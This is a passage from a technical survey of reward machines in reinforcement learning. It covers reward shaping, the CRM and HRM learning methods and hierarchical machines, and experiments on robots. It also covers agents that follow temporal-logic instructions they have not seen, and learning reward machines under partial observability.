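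The theorem is about optimal policies, which an agent in training does not have yet. An agent at (4,6), with every estimate at 0 and α = 0.5, might happen to go up and break the decoration there. Its estimate for "up" then rises to 0.45, and a second breakage raises it to 0.675. Going left to the coffee station gives a reward of 0, and the agent has not yet learned the value of having coffee, so that estimate stays at 0. From then on the agent goes up whenever it is not exploring at random. The true shaped values are 0.9 for going up and 1.63 for going left, but the agent needs a lucky run of random moves to discover that left is better. Under the original reward, breaking the decoration would have left the estimate for "up" at 0, so the agent would not have come to prefer it.

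*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its initial estimates for each state. Given the same experience, both make the same updates. If they explore in the usual way, mostly taking the action with the highest estimate, they also choose actions with the same probabilities. When the estimates are stored in a table, shaping is therefore equivalent to changing their starting values.

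The agent at (4,6) therefore behaves as if it had started with estimates of −0.9 for every action without coffee and −1 for every action with it. These are all too low, since the original task never gives a reward below 0. Breaking a decoration is worth 0, which is higher than the negative values the agent assumes for other actions. Wiewiora warns that estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic estimates keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

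Toro Icarte and colleagues avoided the trap in their tabular experiments by starting every estimate at 2. By Wiewiora's result, shaping makes the effective starting values 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it. The highest values the coffee task allows are 0.9 and 1, so neither starting value is too low. Breaking a decoration therefore yields less than the agent estimated, and the agent tries something else. Shaping may have sped up their tabular Q-learning agents because it lowered starting estimates that were too optimistic. With estimates that start at 0, a designer would probably do better to drop the minus sign and use Φ = v. The effective starting values would then be 0.9 and 1, which are optimistic but not excessively so, and breaking a decoration would be penalized by 0.9 or 1.0 instead of rewarded by that amount.

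*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even when the potential was the true optimal values on a 25 by 25 grid, how quickly the agent learned still depended on its initial estimates. The machine's potential is much cruder. Value iteration over the machine ignores the building, so it works only for simple reward machines and gives the same v(u₀) whether the coffee is one step away or a hundred. The agent receives 0.09 for every step of its search for coffee, whether or not the step brings it closer. To reward the agent for getting closer, the potential would also have to depend on the environment state, and a program could learn such a potential from data.

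## Splitting a task into subtasks, and how the learning methods compare

CRM treats the whole task as one learning problem, whereas hierarchical methods learn a separate skill for each stage and a higher policy that chooses among them. The designer usually has to choose which skills to learn, but a reward machine already lists the task's stages, so software can make that choice automatically.

### One option for each arrow

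The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in 1999. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

In hierarchical learning for reward machines (HRM), Toro Icarte and colleagues create one option ⟨u, v⟩ for every pair of machine states that an arrow connects, including arrows from a state to itself. The agent may start the option whenever the machine is in u. The option's purpose is to move the machine to v, and it stops as soon as the machine leaves u or the episode ends. The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has nine options:

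| Options | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| u₀ → u₁ and u₀ → u₂ | to get coffee first, or mail first |
| u₁ → u₃ and u₂ → u₃ | to get whichever item is missing |
| u₃ → t | to take both to the office |
| u₀ → u₀, u₁ → u₁, u₂ → u₂, u₃ → u₃ | to stay at the same stage |

Staying at the same stage is useful only if the machine rewards the agent for it. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out options for staying at the same stage and options that lead to failure, such as breaking a decoration.

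On every step, each option receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves from u to v, or a penalty r⁻ if it moves from u to some other state. In the gridworld experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0, so an option that led to the wrong state missed the bonus but received no penalty. Every real step updates every option, as in CRM. If the agent steps on a coffee station on its way to the mail, the option for getting coffee first also learns from that step.

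The higher policy has its own estimates, q(s, u, v), of the value of starting option ⟨u, v⟩ at position s. When an option has run for k steps and ended in ⟨s′, u′⟩, the agent moves the estimate towards

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · max q(s′, u′, v′)

The rewards here come from the reward machine and don't include the bonuses. Since the estimate depends on s, the agent can learn to fetch the mail first when the mail room is closer. It also has much less to learn at this level, because a delivery that takes dozens of steps requires choosing an option only three times.

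### Why HRM can settle on a worse route

The two coffee stations in McIlraith's example show the weakness of this method. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the returns are:

| Coffee station | Steps to coffee | Steps from there to the office | Return for the coffee option | Return for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 7 | 18 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 | 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08 |
| Farther | 10 | 3 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 |

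The coffee option gets more reward at the nearer station, so the agent learns to go there and ends up walking 25 steps instead of 13. The higher-level policy cannot correct this because its only useful choice from u₀ is "get coffee", which does not specify a station.

CRM avoids the problem because its update for stepping onto a coffee station includes γ · max q(s′, u₁, a′), the value of being at that particular station with coffee in hand. HRM leaves this term out of an option's update when the machine changes state, so it can converge to a suboptimal policy even in the tabular case, and more training does not help.

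A designer who knew the map could give each station its own proposition and its own machine state. The higher policy could then choose between two coffee options. But the machine would contain a state the reward does not need, and the designer would have to notice in advance that the choice of station matters.

### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM and HRM with a baseline that applies an ordinary learning algorithm to the product MDP. They tested each method with and without shaping and measured average reward per step. Their 2018 paper used discounted reward, which exaggerates small differences in route length. If the best policy finishes in 100 steps and HRM takes 104, HRM scores 0.96 on reward per step, but on normalised discounted reward it scores 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

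In the office world, the agent rotated through four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling A to D, all without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four. HRM learned faster than CRM at first and stayed ahead of the baseline, but it converged to suboptimal policies. In another 60 runs on the coffee-and-mail task alone, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller. With only one task, the agent can reuse each step for fewer machine states.

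The Minecraft-like grid had ten tasks, such as making a bridge or getting a gem, on ten random maps with six trials per map. The methods ranked in the same order, but the gap was much larger because rewards were rarer. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless there.

In the water world, a box of moving coloured balls, the agents used neural networks instead of tables. The researchers ran two trials on each of ten maps. CRM performed best both when the agent learned ten tasks together and when it learned the single task of touching red, green and blue in strict order. HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance.

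The HalfCheetah experiments used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), with 20 runs for each of two tasks. In the first, the simulated robot had 1,000 steps to run as many laps as it could between two points. CRM reached about nine laps by the end of learning and HRM about six. With HRM's options, the robot ran at full speed until it reached a point and then overshot it, while the CRM agent learned to slow down in time to turn.

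The researchers designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run through B, C, D and E to F, and received the reward of 1,000 only at F. Running at full speed to the next point was close to optimal, and one of HRM's options received a bonus at each point. HRM reached F in under 90 steps. CRM took about 120 in some runs and was unreliable, because relabelling a step does not produce a reward if the robot never gets near F.

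These results support using CRM by default, and HRM for tasks where finishing one stage quickly leaves the agent well placed for the next. But the comparison is at equal numbers of environment steps, and CRM and HRM do more computation per step. In the water world, the baseline trained on a batch of 32 stored steps after each action. CRM's batch size was 32 times the number of machine states, and HRM's was 32 times the number of options. Some of their advantage may have come from this extra training, which a baseline with larger batches would have tested.

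### What the extra updates cost

The average running times without shaping were:

| Domain | Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (seconds) | one task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| Office (seconds) | four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Minecraft-like grid (minutes) | one task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Minecraft-like grid (minutes) | ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | one task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
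| Water world (hours) | ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | laps | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | chain | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM makes one for each option, across the machines for all tasks. On the Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline and HRM took about 48 times as long. The exception was HalfCheetah, where HRM was the fastest of the three.

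The extra work is easy to justify on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out parts. It is harder to justify in a fast simulator, unless the baseline cannot learn the task at all, as happened with the HalfCheetah laps. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran plain DDPG on that task for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and its policy was still no better than random.

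### Where shaping hurt

Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two gridworlds but made HRM worse in the office. It made every method worse in the water world with ten tasks and did not help in HalfCheetah.

Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why shaping hurt HRM, but the reward machine for the coffee task suggests one possible reason. Without shaping, the option for fetching coffee earns 0.53 at the nearer station and 0 for breaking a decoration. Shaping adds 0.09 for every step of waiting and 0.9 for a breakage, so the returns become 0.95 and 0.90. The advantage of fetching coffee over breaking a decoration therefore falls from 0.53 to 0.05.

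This can happen because the option's two endings have different potentials, −1 for getting coffee and 0 for breaking a decoration, so the theorem showing that shaping is safe does not apply. With a bonus of 2 instead of 1, the gap between the two returns would be 0.58. That fits the researchers' finding that HRM with shaping did slightly better than HRM alone for some combinations of bonus and starting estimates.

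### Machines that call other machines

HRM has two levels, the options and the policy that chooses among them. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) allows more levels by letting one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In the paper's crafting world, the machine for making a book calls one machine for making paper and another for making leather, in either order. A stack records where to resume after each call.

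A machine may not call itself, even indirectly, so the stack has a fixed maximum height. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent ordinary, "flat" machine. Hierarchies, unlike pushdown reward machines, therefore can't express any task that flat machines can't, but they can be exponentially smaller. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two visits to A, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten machines with three states each then require 1,024 visits, a task for which a flat machine needs 1,025 states.

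The agent learns an option for each call as well as for each single event. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared this method with CRM and with options on flat machines, using a 13 by 13 grid of four rooms with a patch of deadly lava in each. All three learned the simplest of three tasks at a similar rate. On the two harder tasks, the hierarchy learned fastest, and CRM was slowest because it received rewards less often. The hierarchy helped less in small grids, where rewards are easy to find, and in maps without lava, where the agent can reach the goal whichever options it picks.

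The comparison favours options in one respect, because its score would not show detours like the one HRM takes in the office. The score was the undiscounted return, which is 1 for reaching the goal by any route. The hierarchy's options can take similar detours because the agent optimises each subtask separately.

Learned options also help an agent explore. To collect its first successful episodes of a harder task in the lava rooms, an agent that used only single actions needed 128 times as many episodes as one that reused options from simpler tasks. In the water world the ratio was about 10.

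### When the machine's structure helps exploration or memory

A reward machine records the history that matters for the reward, which may not be the history the agent needs to act. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) examine this difference in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They trained five kinds of neural network with memory, and one without, in three environments where the agent sees only part of the state. Some agents also received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations new in the current episode.

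In one environment, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else, so the reward machine needs only one non-terminal state, which would contain no information about the path. One type of exploration bonus raised the success rate of RetNet, a network with a large memory capacity, from 16% to 56%. The GRU, an older design, improved only from 14% to 18% because it could not retain the path that exploration revealed.

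In another environment, the agent must find an object near the start and remember it until reaching a distant junction. The machine needs to record only which object the agent saw, and the same bonus raised the GRU from 50% (chance) to 92%. The last task was to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. Its machine has to store the whole sequence. But the agent sees the symbols whatever it does, so it had nothing to explore and the bonus made almost no difference.

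Intermediate rewards helped only when they marked the right kind of progress. A reward of 0.1 for moving forward along the hidden path raised RetNet's success rate without a bonus to 75%, while frequent small rewards for returning to known squares lowered it to 7%. A designer who adds stages to a reward machine must also choose which kind of progress to reward. However, the study did not test whether reward machines help agents learn, because it used them to classify the tasks and did not show them to the agents.

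*ARM-FM* (2025) tests the machine's rewards directly on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as putting a puck on a shelf. One agent received a reward only for success, and another also received rewards from a machine. With careful tuning, the second agent reached a high success rate, and its rewards could be combined with an exploration bonus. The experiment replaced Meta-World's own detailed reward with the success-only reward, so it shows that a machine is better than almost no guidance but doesn't show whether it is better than a reward an expert has tuned by hand.

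### Robots

Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) at Google used reward machines with a simulated robot arm in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*. The arm learned from camera images to stack two blocks and to place three coloured blocks on their plates. Hard-coded detectors supplied the facts recorded in the reward machine's states, such as which block the gripper held.

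The machine state helped even though these tasks are Markov and the image already contains what the machine state records. In the stacking task, the agent should pick up a block when two are on the table and put one down when only one is. A network of the same type could easily learn to tell images of these two situations apart when trained to do so, but the Q-learning agent failed to learn the distinction from rewards. An agent with shaping alone needed 1,500 training steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and one that also had the machine state needed 200.

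Shaping worked well here with neural networks, although it had failed in the water world. One likely reason is that the potential had the opposite sign, so it rose towards the goal instead of falling. A correct move then gives a reward of 0, and a wasted move gives a negative reward. The tasks also suited shaping unusually well because a single pick or place can move the machine to its next state, whereas in the water world the agent may need many steps to touch the next ball.

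DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) provide the strongest evidence from hardware in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*. They noted that most earlier work on reward machines had not gone beyond toy domains. Their propositions represent which of a four-legged robot's feet touch the ground, and each machine describes one of six gaits. A trot needs two states, one for each diagonal pair of legs, and no gait needs more than five.

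The robot's reward for walking well is multiplied by 1,000 whenever it reaches the next pose. This rewarded stepping as fast as possible, so DeFazio and colleagues added a minimum time between poses, which an operator can adjust. They trained each gait in simulation for at least 100 million steps and transferred all six policies to a real Unitree A1 robot without further training. The robot produced the intended sequences of footfalls on an outdoor concrete path.

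In simulation, agents that received the machine state learned every gait more efficiently than agents without it. Agents given the last 12 time steps instead did no better than the others without the machine state. But the minimum time between poses was typically 6 to 12 steps, so this history often covered only one or two poses, and a longer one might have worked better. The experiment supports using the machine state as a memory on a real robot, but it did not use CRM or HRM, so the evidence for these two faster learning methods still comes only from simulation.

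Other robotics work is at an earlier stage or takes a different approach. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Baert, Leroux and Simoens inferred reward machines from visual demonstrations. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) recovered a reward machine for a warehouse robot in a small discrete world. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues specified gaits for a simulated robot without a reward machine. They used a temporal logic that measures how closely a movement satisfies a formula, which gives the robot a graded reward throughout the movement.

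Many roboticists now use large pretrained models to judge a robot's progress. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) covers 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. These models can be used where nobody has written event detectors. Detecting events was unusually easy for DeFazio and colleagues because force sensors in the robot's feet directly measure contact with the ground.

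## Agents that follow temporal-logic instructions they have not seen

The learning methods described so far train an agent for particular reward machines. The agent's neural network receives the machine state as a one-hot vector, whose positions mean nothing in any other task. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee and then mail may therefore have to train again before it can fetch mail and then coffee. A temporal-logic formula is a better input because different formulas share parts. An agent that has seen "red", "green" and "eventually" in training might follow a new formula that combines them. The Toronto group's work on this problem uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that it contains only what remains to be done.

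### Progression, rule by rule

Bacchus and Kabanza published progression in 2000 as part of a method for guiding a planner's search. Write prog(σ, φ) for what remains of the formula φ after a step with label σ, and ∨ for "or". There are five rules:

| Formula | What remains after a step with label σ |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prog(σ, φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ) |
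| next φ | φ |
| φ until ψ | prog(σ, ψ) ∨ [prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ until ψ)] |

Under the last rule, either ψ starts to hold on this step, or φ holds on this step and the whole "until" formula carries over to the next one. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", so its rule simplifies to prog(σ, φ) ∨ eventually φ.

The task "reach red, then green" is eventually (red ∧ eventually green). Suppose the agent wanders over green, then reaches red, crosses an empty patch and comes back to green:

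| Step | Label | Remaining formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {green} | eventually (red ∧ eventually green) | 0 |
| 2 | {red} | eventually green | 0 |
| 3 | { } | eventually green | 0 |
| 4 | {green} | true | 1 |

On step 1, "red" becomes false, which makes the whole bracket false, and only the carried-over copy of the formula survives. The early visit to green counts for nothing. On step 2, "red" becomes true and "eventually green" stays as it was, so the rules give

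eventually green ∨ eventually (red ∧ eventually green).

Any future that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so software can shorten the formula to "eventually green". A formula can also become false. If the task is "¬yellow until red" and the label is {yellow}, both halves of the "until" rule are false, so the agent receives −1.

A sequence satisfies a formula exactly when the sequence from the next step on satisfies the progressed formula. The agent therefore does not need to store the labels it has already seen. The three formulas in the table play the same role as three machine states but, unlike machine states, a formula such as "eventually green" means the same thing whichever task it came from.

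### Learning every remaining formula at once

The group first used progression in LPOPL (LTL progression for off-policy learning), which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) presented in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*. LPOPL applies progression to each training task, with every possible label, until no new formulas appear. The agent keeps a separate Q-function for each formula and updates all of them after every step, as QRM does for machine states. The reward in each update is 1 if the step makes that formula true. Tasks can share Q-functions. For example, "red, then green" and "blue, then green" both leave "eventually green" after their first stage, so one Q-function serves the last stage of both. LPOPL kept the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning and outperformed the leading methods of the time on random Minecraft-like grids.

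An LPOPL agent trained on "red, then green" can also follow "eventually green", because it learned a Q-function for that subtask. It has no Q-function for "green, then red". Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that a new formula may contain subtasks the agent never trained on.

### One policy for all formulas

In 2021, Vaezipoor and colleagues presented LTL2Action, which replaces the list of Q-functions with one policy π(a | s, φ) that takes the formula as an input. They train it in a "Taskable MDP", which is like the product MDP but has the remaining formula φ in place of the machine state. Each episode starts with a random formula from a training distribution, and progression updates the formula after every step. As with the coffee formulas, the agent receives 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

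Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't need a memory, even though the reward for satisfying a formula depends on history. The best policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula earns the same expected discounted return as the best policy that sees the whole history and the original instruction. This follows because progression preserves meaning, so the rewards in the Taskable MDP match those of the original task, and every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

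The theorem applies only to optimal policies for formulas in the training distribution. A lookup table with a row for each training formula could meet the theorem's conditions and still be useless for a new instruction. Experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network generalises to new formulas.

### Two rooms with locking doors

A simpler way to follow new instructions is to learn one skill per proposition and run the skills in the order the formula requires. Vaezipoor and colleagues call agents that work this way myopic, and give an example in which doors lock as soon as the agent goes through them.

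Suppose there are two rooms. Both contain a blue square, but the left room also has a green square and the right room a red one. Half of the time the task is "blue, then green", and otherwise it is "blue, then red". A myopic agent starts with the subgoal "reach blue" in both cases, so it can't choose its room according to the task. If it goes left with probability p, it succeeds with probability

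½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Making the agent better at reaching blue squares would not help. An LTL2Action agent sees "eventually (blue ∧ eventually green)" from the first step, so it can learn to go left.

HRM has the same weakness, but with the coffee stations it only made the agent walk farther, while here it makes the agent fail the whole task. The reward also doesn't show the failure, since an agent locked in the wrong room receives 0 rather than −1. The progression rules don't account for doors, so no finite number of steps can make "eventually green" false.

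### Reading the formula

LTL2Action encodes the formula with a graph neural network, in which the operators and propositions are linked nodes. For "eventually (red ∧ eventually green)", the outer "eventually" is at the top, with ∧ below it, then "red" and the inner "eventually", and "green" at the bottom. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that identifies its symbol. In each round, every node combines its vector with those of the nodes directly below it. The network uses different weights for an operator's left and right sides because "a until b" and "b until a" are different tasks. After three rounds, information about green has reached the top node, and the policy uses that node's vector as its description of the task.

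An untrained agent has to learn what "until" means and how to navigate at the same time. Vaezipoor and colleagues separate the two by first training the module that reads formulas in an environment where the agent picks a proposition on each step and that proposition becomes true. Given "¬yellow until red", the agent immediately gets a reward of 1 if it picks red and −1 if it picks yellow. It learns the logic easily there, and the researchers then move the trained module to the real environment. This reduced the amount of experience the agent needed. But the pretraining environment has no distances or walls, so the agent can't learn there which of two rooms to enter.

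### The 2021 experiments

Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced two environments that most later papers reuse. LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid with 12 letters, each placed on two random squares. An agent that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite one. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot accelerates and steers around a walled area with eight circular zones in four colours. It detects the zones by lidar, which measures distances along many beams.

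The agent was given two types of instructions. In one, it had to complete several sequences of propositions, in any order relative to each other. In the other, it had to reach some propositions while avoiding others, as in "¬a until (b ∧ (¬c until d))". The largest task set had about 10³⁹ distinct formulas. An agent that trains for 15 million steps, as in some later experiments, can see at most 15 million of them, so almost every test formula is new.

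The baselines included an agent that could not see the instruction, a myopic agent that saw only which propositions would immediately make or undo progress, and recurrent networks that read the formula as a string of symbols. The graph network with progression generalised best to formulas larger than those in training.

Jackermeier and Abate later found that LTL2Action was much less reliable on long instructions that included something to avoid. After training on shorter formulas in LetterWorld, it completed 89% of tasks that required reaching 12 letters in order, but only 13% of tasks with six stages and a letter to avoid in each. These results come from a team with a competing method, although that team also tried training LTL2Action on more complex formulas and found that it performed worse.

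In 2022, the Toronto group applied the same idea to text-based games. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues found that leading agents for these games performed about equally well with and without the written instructions, which suggests that the agents were ignoring them. The researchers gave an agent the instructions as LTL formulas and updated the formulas by progression as the game went on. This agent performed better than the earlier ones across more than 500 games.

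### Skills that take account of what comes next

Learning a skill for each proposition is still attractive, because skills are reusable and an agent given a whole formula has to learn what the operators mean. Xu and Fekri (2022), in *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, keep the skills but make each one depend on the subgoals that follow. In their example, the agent must collect wood, a diamond and an axe, in that order, and loses 0.1 reward per move. Taking the nearer wood makes the whole route longer, so the agent can't finish within the limit of 12 moves. Their skill for "wood" receives "diamond, axe" as an extra input and also learns from the rewards for those later subgoals, so the agent can choose the farther wood. Jackermeier and Abate note that the method covers only a fragment of LTL, which excludes conjunction and tasks that go on forever.

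Tasks that go on forever are a problem for LTL2Action too. For example, "always eventually A" tells the agent to keep coming back to A. After a visit to A, progression returns the same formula. After any other step, it returns "eventually A ∧ always eventually A", which simplifies to the same formula. So the formula given to the agent never changes, and the agent's reward is always 0, however often it visits A.

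Jackermeier and Abate avoid this by using a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences and accepts those that visit an accepting state infinitely often. DeepLTL works as follows:

1. In training, the agent practises short random sequences of subgoals, each with labels to reach and labels to avoid. It earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for hitting something it should avoid.
2. For a new formula, software builds the automaton and searches it for every path that leads to a loop through an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of the kind the agent practised.
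3. The agent estimates its chances on each sequence from its current position, follows the best one, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Suppose the task is to reach green or yellow and never touch blue. There are two sequences, one for reaching green and one for reaching yellow. If a blue zone lies in front of the green one, the estimate for green is lower and the agent heads for yellow. On a layout designed to test this, DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes and LTL2Action in 50.2%. A 2023 method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu, which doesn't consider what it must avoid when it picks a route, succeeded in 9.2%.

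DeepLTL also handled long instructions. After training on sequences of at most three subgoals in LetterWorld, it completed 98% of the 12-letter tasks and 95% of the six-stage avoidance tasks. It also reached 98% on a complex formula whose automaton has 656 states. But it reached only 82% on the much shorter instruction to avoid five letters until reaching f, and then reach g. Each letter occupies two squares, so ten of the 49 squares are forbidden. Difficulty evidently depends more on the environment than on the size of the formula.

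### Is looking ahead worth it?

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) returned to the myopic approach in *One Subgoal at a Time*. They reasoned that an agent that reads whole sequences will meet unfamiliar ones when the instructions get longer, whereas an agent that sees only one subgoal never will. Their method, GenZ-LTL, treats things to avoid as hard constraints, separate from the reward for progress. It also simplifies the robot's observations, because once the subgoal is fixed, the robot needs to know only whether to reach or avoid a zone, not whether the zone is blue or magenta.

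On the four hardest ZoneEnv formulas tested, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time on average, DeepLTL 87% and LTL2Action 12%. On an endless task that required visiting blue and green in turn while avoiding the other two colours, GenZ-LTL broke the avoidance rule in 7% of episodes and DeepLTL in 39%. GenZ-LTL also sets a time limit on each subgoal. When an instruction allowed either "blue and green at once" or magenta, in a world where blue and green zones never overlap, the other agents got stuck trying for the impossible option, while GenZ-LTL abandoned it and went to magenta.

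This is consistent with the locking-doors example because nothing in the standard ZoneEnv locks. A greedy choice there may lengthen the route, but it rarely makes the task impossible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can fail on a solvable task because it commits to one subgoal at a time.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed the environment so that foresight matters. In their version of ZoneEnv, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode when the robot first enters a purple one. The success rates on three tasks that require thinking ahead were:

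| Method | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| GenZ-LTL | 49% | 65% | 51% |
| DeepLTL | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| StructLTL (their method) | 94% | 94% | 92% |

GenZ-LTL's success rate falls to little more than half, as the locked-doors example suggests it would. LTL2Action does worse, even though its input contains the whole remaining task, which is provably enough for an optimal policy. Its difficulty must therefore be in learning such a policy. When GenZ-LTL succeeded, it was the fastest of the four methods, taking about 180 steps on the first task compared with 238 for StructLTL. For a robot in a building where every mistake is reversible, the myopic GenZ-LTL might still be the better choice.

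### New combinations and new words

StructLTL's other improvement is in how it handles propositions that can be true together. DeepLTL lists every label that allows progress. With four propositions a, b, c and d, that list might be {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. StructLTL replaces the list with the shortest equivalent condition, "a ∧ ¬c", and builds its description of the condition from the parts. Each extra proposition can double the length of the list but may leave the condition unchanged.

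Jackermeier and colleagues tested the difference in a simulated warehouse, where a robot can be in a certain region while carrying a crate, a vase or both. They trained agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then tested them on conditions that joined three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes on the six test tasks. DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% on three of the tasks and at most 12% on the others. A version of GenZ-LTL without its simplified observations, which don't apply in the warehouse, succeeded in 45% to 77%. An agent that can handle formulas of unfamiliar length can therefore still fail when a condition combines propositions in an unfamiliar way.

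A larger vocabulary also makes training harder. When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of coloured regions in another simulated world from 8 to 20, success rates fell and varied more between training runs. They suggest that in some runs the agent never learns to reach a particular region, and so fails every instruction that mentions it, even if it can follow the rest.

Propositions that were absent from training are even harder to handle, because these agents learn a separate vector for each proposition and have no useful one for a colour or letter they have not seen. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations reduce the problem when a robot senses every kind of zone in the same way. In January 2026, Cloete and colleagues proposed a more general approach in which propositions take parameters, so that an agent can learn about a family of events instead of each event separately.

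LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL assume a correct labelling function. Their agents can follow a new instruction about a crate, for example, only because a program reports without error whether the robot is carrying one. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case where the agent must connect the propositions to its raw observations.

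## Learning a reward machine from experience

So far, a person has given the agents their tasks, as either a reward machine or a formula. An agent can also infer a reward machine from its own experience, which is useful when nobody has written one. The Toronto group also tried this because a reward machine can serve as memory for an agent that sees only part of its environment.

Researchers model this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is an MDP with a set of observations O and a probability ω(o | s) of observing o when the true state is s. The agent sees o but not s. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has seen and done, so a policy based only on the latest observation can fail however long the agent trains.

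The group presented its method at NeurIPS in 2019, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, and published an extended version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Its main example, described in *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), has three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. The agent sees only the room it is in, so the hallway looks the same before it presses the button, after it does so, and after it finds the blue room empty, but the right move is different each time.

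Toro Icarte and his co-authors chose to look for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. In the cookie example, it has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. Another possible goal is the smallest machine that outputs the right rewards, but here that machine has only one state, which outputs 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise, so it cannot remember anything. A third is the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. Three states are enough for that, one each for pressing the button, checking the blue room, and going to the green room if the blue one was empty. But comparing machines this way requires an optimal policy for each, which the researchers considered too much computation.

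### Prediction as the objective

A machine is "perfect" if its current state uₜ, together with the latest observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy over pairs of observation and machine state is then also optimal for the POMDP. They also prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. A belief state is the probability of each true state, given the agent's history. Their proof uses one machine state for each belief state and one proposition for each pair of action and observation, which is many more propositions than a designer would normally supply.

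Predicting raw observations is expensive, especially if they are images. The method therefore predicts only labels, and only which labels are possible, not how likely each one is. Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have come directly after label σ in the data when the machine was in state u. The search minimises

Σ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|

over every step of every trace, or recorded episode. The logarithm comes from treating all the labels in the set as equally likely, which gives each a probability of 1/|N|, and then maximising the probability of the data. The constraints are that the machine has at most a chosen number of states, starts every trace in u₀, and always moves to the same next state from a given state and label.

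For an agent about to leave the hallway, the costs are:

| Machine state | Labels that can come next | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The only state of the one-state machine | orange, blue, blue with cookie, green, green with cookie | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| No cookie | orange, blue, green | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Cookie in one of the two rooms | orange, blue, blue with cookie, green, green with cookie | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
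| Cookie in the green room | orange, blue, green with cookie | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Cookie in the blue room | orange, blue with cookie, green | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

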